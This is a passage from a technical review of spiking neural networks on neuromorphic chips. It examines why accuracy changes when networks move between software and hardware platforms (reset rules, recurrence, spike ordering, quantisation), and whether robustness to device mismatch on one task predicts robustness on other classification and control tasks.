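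The two Braille networks do not show which reset rule transfers better between platforms, because they differ in other ways. The one that resets to zero has 38 hidden neurons and a constant bias input to each neuron, while the other has 40 hidden neurons and no biases. SpiNNaker2's software converts biases only approximately, which may be why SpiNNaker2 lost ten points on the network with biases and none on the other. The platforms also differ in some way that is missing from the published equations. Pedersen and colleagues describe Spyx's neuron as the same as snnTorch's, yet with reset to zero Spyx scored 84.29% and snnTorch scored 95.0%.

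### Why recurrence makes it worse

In a feed-forward network, a wrong spike can affect each later layer and then leaves the network, but in a recurrent network it returns to the same layer at the next step and can cause more wrong spikes there. If each wrong spike causes 1.1 others on average, one error grows to about 1.6 after five layers and about 117 after 50 recurrent steps. If each causes 0.8, the errors die out in both cases. Recurrence therefore does harm only when the network is sensitive enough for errors to multiply.

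A delay also changes the effect of feedback. Suppose two neurons, P and Q, inhibit each other, and P reaches its threshold at step 10 and Q at step 11. If P's spike takes one step to arrive, it suppresses Q, but if it takes two, Q has already fired, and Q's spike inhibits P.

In *Brain-inspired spike-timing plasticity for reliable label-efficient event-camera vision* (2026), researchers moved a small network to the Lava simulator. Without inhibition between neurons, the spike counts matched the original exactly. With inhibition, a one-step delay prevented the winning neuron from silencing the others within the same step, as it did in the original. The researchers used a weaker substitute, and the two versions agreed on 42 of 47 test cases.

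Recurrence causes little disagreement between platforms that use the same update rule. *Parallelized Hierarchical Connectome* (2026) ran recurrent spiking networks on four conventional processors. Two gave identical predictions for all 1,880 test samples, and the other two differed on three and four samples. The only source of disagreement was small rounding errors when adding numbers, which rarely grew large enough to change a prediction.

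Shoesmith, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications*, show that networks can also keep their accuracy on Loihi 2, the chip that did worst in the Braille test. They trained recurrent networks with 256 to 1,024 hidden neurons on two spoken-word datasets, then adjusted the weights so that Loihi's neuron equation matched the one used in training. They copied the leak factors directly, at 12 bits, instead of recalculating them from time constants, and scaled the thresholds along with the 8-bit weights. Accuracy did not fall significantly, even though they rounded only after training. The on-chip scores come from one network of each size, compared with five in simulation.

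Network size probably contributes as well. The Braille networks have only about 40 hidden neurons, so each one matters more. In *SNAP-V* (2026), a feed-forward digit classifier on a new digital accelerator deviated from software by 2.62% overall, and by more with only 16 or 32 neurons. The N-MNIST network is much larger and its neurons have no leak, so the leak factor and the order of leak and check cannot affect it. The digit and Braille networks therefore differ in more than whether they are feed-forward or recurrent.

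Leaky feed-forward networks have transferred with little loss in other tests, however. In *Learning Scalable Temporal Representations in Spiking Neural Networks Without Labels* (2025), deep networks typically lost 0.4 to 1.2% when the researchers moved them from PyTorch to Lava-DL, Intel's deep-learning software for Loihi.

### When the order of spikes is not repeatable

With some digital designs, even a single chip can process the same input differently from run to run, because the design does not fix the order in which spikes arrive. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 receives inputs of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5 within one time step. The sum is 0.7, so the neuron should not fire. But if the chip checks the threshold after each arrival and the negative input comes last, the potential reaches 1.2 and the neuron fires.

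Training software never produces this error, because each layer waits for all its inputs. Loihi makes its cores wait for one another at every step to prevent it, but Speck does not. Speck also had the lowest digit score in the NIR test, though Pedersen and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

Koopman, Yousefzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Layer Synchronization in Spiking Neural Networks*, measured the effect in a simulator that processes eight randomly chosen spikes at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent for ordinarily trained networks and for networks trained with the same random order.

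| Task | Ordinary training, layers wait | Ordinary training, random order | Trained with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST digits | 94.9 | 62.5 | 95.6 |
| Spoken digits | 78.3 | 75.0 | 79.6 |
| DVS-Gesture | 73.9 | 70.1 | 77.7 |

The N-MNIST network lost 32 points, whereas Pedersen and colleagues' network lost about three on Speck. Koopman and colleagues deliberately used narrow, deep networks to expose the problem. Their simulator also stops processing a time step soon after the first output spike, so it ignores later spikes that could correct a wrong answer. Their result is closer to a worst case than a forecast for Speck, but it shows that a feed-forward network is not automatically safe. Training with the random order removed the loss on all three tasks.

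### Whether quantisation-aware training closes the gap

Pedersen and colleagues rounded their networks only after training, and suggest that quantisation-aware training might recover some of the lost accuracy. Later tests support this only for the accuracy lost to rounding.

Arfa, Vogginger and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Deployment of Spiking Neural Networks on SpiNNaker2 for DVS Gesture Recognition*, moved a leaky feed-forward network from snnTorch to SpiNNaker2 through NIR. Accuracy fell from 95.07% to 94.0% with 8-bit rounding after training, and from 94.69% to 94.13% with quantisation-aware training. On the chip, the two methods differ by 0.13 points, which is less than one recording in a test set of a few hundred. Arfa and colleagues prefer quantisation-aware training because of its smaller drop, but that network also started with lower accuracy.

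The chip also differed in ways that training with rounded weights does not address. Its memory held only about 600 milliseconds of each gesture, out of about six seconds, and Arfa and colleagues suspect that snnTorch and SpiNNaker2 apply the reset at different moments.

Rounding did far more damage in *A Diagonal Structured State Space Model on Loihi 2* (2024), which tested a recurrent network whose neurons send multi-bit numbers instead of plain spikes. On the hardest of three tasks, rounding cut accuracy from 86.53% at full precision to 71.74%. Further training with simulated rounding raised it to 84.13% on the chip. The simulation closely copied Loihi 2's arithmetic, including the 16-bit factors that rescale the results.

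Results on a chip can still differ from simulated ones if the simulation reproduces the chip's arithmetic less exactly. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) reports that quantisation-aware training preserved the quality of a non-spiking audio network when its numbers were only rounded. Quality fell in a simulation of the integer arithmetic, and fell further on Loihi 2. One difference was that numbers could overflow on the chip, while the simulation held them at the maximum.

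A tester can find most of these problems before buying a chip. Combining the two leak factors, the two orders of leak and check, the two reset rules and an optional one-step delay in the feedback gives 16 versions of a network, and each needs one pass through the test set. If accuracy varies widely among them, the network depends on details of its training software, and its developers should retrain it with the target chip's rules. Detecting an unrepeatable spike order requires repeated runs on the chip itself, like those Lee and colleagues did on their FPGA. If the answers change between runs, the chip has trial noise, even though all its arithmetic is digital.

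## Whether robustness on one task predicts robustness on another

A developer who reads that a training method protects a heartbeat classifier from mismatch usually has another task in mind, such as recognising speech or steering a robot. The evidence suggests that the published result is a poor guide to how much accuracy the new network will lose, and only a rough guide to which training method will keep that loss smallest.

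### How much accuracy each task loses

Büchel and colleagues simulated mismatch in their heartbeat, speech and clothing networks. The heartbeat and speech networks were recurrent spiking networks of the same design, with about 65,000 trainable parameters. The clothing network was a non-spiking image classifier with about 500,000, so comparing it with the other two changes both the task and the architecture. The table gives the loss after ordinary training, in percentage points.

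| Task | Clean accuracy | ζ = 0.1 | ζ = 0.2 | ζ = 0.3 | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 99.07% | 0.12 | 1.85 | 6.10 | 22.52 | 40.40 |
| Speech | 80.86% | 1.14 | 3.90 | 8.55 | 23.70 | 40.16 |
| Clothing (non-spiking) | 91.30% | 0.85 | 3.37 | 8.60 | 30.16 | 54.37 |

At a mismatch of ζ = 0.1, the speech network lost nearly ten times as many points as the heartbeat network, but at ζ = 0.7 they lost the same number. The heartbeat result therefore predicts the speech result poorly at the mismatch levels of real chips, and predicts it well only at levels where neither network is usable.

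Which task is most affected also depends on the measure. At ζ = 0.3, heartbeat classification lost the fewest points of accuracy, but its error rate rose more than sevenfold, while the error rate doubled for clothing and rose by less than half for speech.

A simple model reproduces much of this pattern. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and call the lead of the right answer over the wrong one the margin. If margins across the test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the accuracy is Φ(μ/σ). Mismatch adds a random error with standard deviation s to each margin, and the accuracy becomes

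Φ( μ / √(σ² + s²) )

An easy task with a clean accuracy of 99% and a hard one with 81%, about the same as heartbeats and speech, lose 0.3 and 1.0 points respectively if s is 0.3σ. The losses are 4.0 and 7.7 points if s equals σ, and 22 and 20 points if s is 3σ. The hard task loses accuracy sooner because many of its inputs have margins close to zero, so a small error changes the answer. A large error exceeds nearly every margin, and the easy task then loses more because its accuracy started higher. The model cannot predict the loss on a new task, because the same ζ produces a different s in each network.

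Image noise shows the same pattern. Zha and colleagues tested the same network design, VGG-9, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Without protective training, it scored 92.94% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 73.80% on clean CIFAR-100 images. Mild Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.6 on CIFAR-100, but the strongest noise in the study lowered it by about 28 on both. Each CIFAR-100 image has 99 possible wrong classes instead of nine, so the closest wrong class is usually nearer to the right one.

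The absolute losses should be interpreted with care, however. The CIFAR-10 network was still 78% accurate under noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, whereas the networks of Yang and colleagues fell to between 61% and 77% at 0.20. Zha and colleagues probably trained on noisy images as well.

### Whether the best method stays the best

The next table gives the mean accuracy, in percent, at ζ = 0.5 for all seven training methods that Büchel and colleagues compared. AWP and AMP also search for harmful weight changes during training, but AWP is meant to resist crafted inputs and AMP to improve accuracy on new data.

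| Training | Heartbeats | Speech | Clothing (non-spiking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and worst-case search | 94.86 | 72.67 | 89.36 |
| Weight noise | 94.44 | 67.41 | 87.82 |
| Dropout | 87.56 | 69.80 | 71.74 |
| Worst-case search | 86.22 | 73.40 | 85.96 |
| AWP | 80.32 | 63.98 | 82.59 |
| Ordinary | 76.55 | 57.16 | 61.14 |
| AMP | 73.36 | 59.91 | 60.60 |

Weight noise scores 6.9 points higher than dropout on heartbeats but 2.4 points lower on speech. The architecture, the strength of the weight noise and the dropout rate are the same for both tasks, so they cannot explain the reversal. The ranking for heartbeats is closer to the one for clothing (rank correlation 0.89, where 1 means an identical order) than to the one for speech (0.71).

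Each figure comes from only two trained networks, so a lucky training run could explain a gap of 2.4 points. The gap grows to 6.8 points at ζ = 0.7, which makes luck less likely. But weight noise is still slightly ahead on speech at ζ = 0.3, and the order reverses only at about 0.35. On a chip with a ζ of 0.1 to 0.2, such as DYNAP-SE, weight noise is a better choice than dropout for all three tasks.

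The broad order of the training methods carried over between tasks. Noise combined with the search came first or second on every task, and ordinary training and AMP took the last two places. Part of this consistency comes from tuning, because Büchel and colleagues set the strength of the search separately for speech.

An easy task can also be useless for ranking methods. On the heartbeat task at ζ = 0.1, six of the seven methods scored within 0.16 points of one another, less than the typical difference between simulated chips, so picking the best of those six is almost random.

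Model rankings can change between datasets even without a disturbance. *Improving Liver Disease Diagnosis with SNNDeep* (2025) compared spiking and non-spiking classifiers on two sets of liver scans, and their ranking was not fully consistent. A tester who finds that the ranking under noise changes between datasets should therefore check whether the clean ranking changes too.

### From photographs to event cameras

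Yang and colleagues tested six neuron models on CIFAR-10 photographs and on the event-camera datasets CIFAR10-DVS and DVS-Gesture. The table gives accuracy in percent at the strongest disturbance in each test. ILIF adds two inhibitory variables to the ordinary neuron, and GLIF has learned gates that control how it combines several biological features. The noise levels for photographs and events are not comparable, so only the ranking of the models within each column is meaningful.

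| Neuron | Photographs, Gaussian noise | CIFAR10-DVS, noisy pixels | Gestures, noisy pixels | CIFAR10-DVS, half the steps blank | Gestures, half the steps blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KvLIF | 77.02 | 69.00 | 75.69 | 65.00 | 94.10 |
| ILIF | 76.61 | 64.40 | 56.25 | 63.80 | 88.54 |
| CLIF | 74.98 | 60.30 | 57.29 | 57.70 | 90.97 |
| GLIF | 74.97 | 31.30 | 58.68 | 43.70 | 93.06 |
| Ordinary, reset to zero | 71.82 | 61.20 | 52.08 | 61.60 | 60.07 |
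| Ordinary, reset by subtraction | 60.75 | 58.80 | 66.32 | 55.10 | 89.93 |

GLIF beats both ordinary neurons on photographs and comes last by a wide margin on event recordings of similar pictures. The last two columns are the cleanest comparison because both use a VGG-11 network, ten time steps and the same disturbance. Without KvLIF, the ranking of the neurons on one set is almost the reverse of that on the other (rank correlation −0.8).

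One plausible reason is that a gesture is a movement, so a neuron has to combine evidence from different moments. A neuron that resets to zero loses its earlier input at every spike, so it has little left to combine when half the steps are missing. A recording of a still picture contains similar information at every step, so this loss matters less. Accuracy on undisturbed gestures did not predict this weakness, since the neuron that resets to zero scored 96.88%, slightly more than the one that resets by subtraction (96.18%).

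KvLIF comes first in every column, which is some evidence that its advantage carries over. The order of the other methods is more informative, because Yang and colleagues designed KvLIF and adjusted one of its settings for each dataset.

Image size may also matter, since Zhang and colleagues' burst neurons outperformed a non-spiking network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but not on ImageNet.

### Control tasks, where errors return as inputs

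If a classifier mislabels one picture, the next picture is still the same. A controller's mistake changes what its sensors report next, so errors can grow or shrink over a run. In the simplest model, the distance x from the intended path follows

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + e(t)

where e(t) is the error the network makes at step t, and a describes how the machine and its controller respond to an existing deviation. If a is 0.9, a constant error e leads to a deviation of 10e, while independent random errors of the same size lead to about 2.3e. If a is 1.02, the constant error has grown to about 85e after 50 steps and the random errors to about 12e. The task determines a large part of a, so equally accurate networks can do well on one control task and fail on another.

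*Error Amplification Limits ANN-to-SNN Conversion in Continuous Control* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulated robots by converting trained non-spiking controllers into spiking ones, which makes each action slightly inaccurate. In the HalfCheetah running task, the score fell by less than 0.5% when the spiking network chose actions only in situations that the original controller had encountered. When the spiking network's own actions determined the situations, the score fell substantially, even if the original controller was the one being scored.

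The spiking copy's errors did not cancel, because they tended to point in the same direction from one decision to the next, whereas the original controller tended to counteract deviations. Device mismatch would probably do similar harm, since a wrong weight gives a similar error whenever a similar situation arises, but Xu and colleagues did not test it.

The loss varied enormously between tasks. With 64 time steps per decision, the plain spiking controllers kept the following share of the original score:

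| Task (from camera images) | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 96% |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 92% |
| Walking on four legs | 86% |
| Running | 67% |
| Swinging up a two-link pendulum | 41% |
| Reaching for a target | 36% |

Xu and colleagues then carried part of each neuron's leftover potential into the next decision, which broke up the repeated errors and raised the average from 70% to 92%. They note that existing conversion methods work well for classification and for control with a fixed list of actions. In both cases, a small error matters only if it changes which option ranks highest.

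In the pole-balancing task of Olin-Ammentorp and colleagues, the network selects one of two actions, moving the cart left or right. Random firing made these networks more tolerant of weight errors, much as random thresholds did for the digit classifiers of Zheng and colleagues. The advantage may therefore extend from classification to control, although the two studies made their neurons random in different ways.

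Run length also affects the result. Suppose a disturbed controller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error at each step. It would survive 98% of runs of 200 steps but only 22% of runs of 15,000 steps, the limit in the 2019 study. In *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform*, Arfa, Vogginger and Mayr (2025) report that their pole-balancing network reached the maximum score on the chip with 8-bit weights, but their 200-step runs would be too short to reveal a small loss of reliability.

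Their network for the second task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, also tolerated rounding, but only after a different adjustment. Before rounding, they multiplied the weights by a factor and cut off any value outside the 8-bit range. The best factor was 3 for the pole and 32 for the pendulum. A factor of 32 cuts off every weight larger than about 3% of the largest one, but without it many of the pendulum network's small weights would have rounded to almost zero. They also had to search for new thresholds on the chip for each task. Tolerance of 8-bit weights on the pole task is therefore weak evidence of tolerance on the pendulum task with the same settings.

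Feedback can also correct errors. In the pursuit task of Qu and colleagues, the simulated circuit's steering output differed from the software network's by an average of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predator caught its prey in 480 of 500 runs. The predator moves 1.3 units per step and the prey moves 1, so even with a heading that is 30° off, the predator covers 1.13 units in the right direction and gains on prey that flees directly away from it. Qu and colleagues give no capture rate for the software network, so some of the 20 failures may not be due to the hardware.

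In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025), a simulated arm also adjusted when the researchers moved its target each time it got there, usually reaching the new position within a few control cycles without further training. This shows that the controller responds to feedback, but the test changed the goal, not the network, so the arm may still fail with mismatched weights.

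### What a fair test would hold constant

To isolate the effect of the task, a tester would train networks of the same size and design on several tasks, match their clean accuracy as closely as possible, and apply the same disturbance to each. In the margin model, two tasks with equal clean accuracy have the same μ/σ, so any difference in accuracy loss comes from how strongly the disturbance moves the outputs. Accuracy is hard to match between a heartbeat task and a speech task, but easier within one dataset, where a tester could, for example, vary the number of CIFAR-100 classes and the amount of training data until two networks score alike.

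A ranking based on only a few tasks can arise by chance. If two methods are equally good and each task favours one of them at random, the same method wins every task one time in four with three tasks and one time in 32 with six. Each method also needs several training runs per task, because two runs are too few to tell whether a two-point gap is real.

The study by Zha and colleagues comes closest to testing this, with one network design, six training methods and the same noise on three image sets. Their own method scored highest in 15 of the 18 combinations of noise and dataset. The ordinary information-bottleneck method was less consistent. Under the strongest noise, it beat plain training by 1.0 point on pictures of clothing but scored 0.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. But the clean accuracies differed, the gaps are small, and the researchers leave tests on a physical chip to future work.

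Very little of this evidence goes beyond small datasets. Mismatch tests on spiking networks have mostly used heartbeats, a few spoken commands or handwritten digits, with ten classes or fewer. Tests with deleted spikes reached CIFAR-100. Rounding tests and Zhang and colleagues' tests on corrupted images extended to ImageNet, but Zhang and colleagues tested attacks with crafted inputs only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested KvLIF only on classification. The control results above come from simulated carts, robots and predators, and none of those studies tested a classifier and a controller under the same disturbance.
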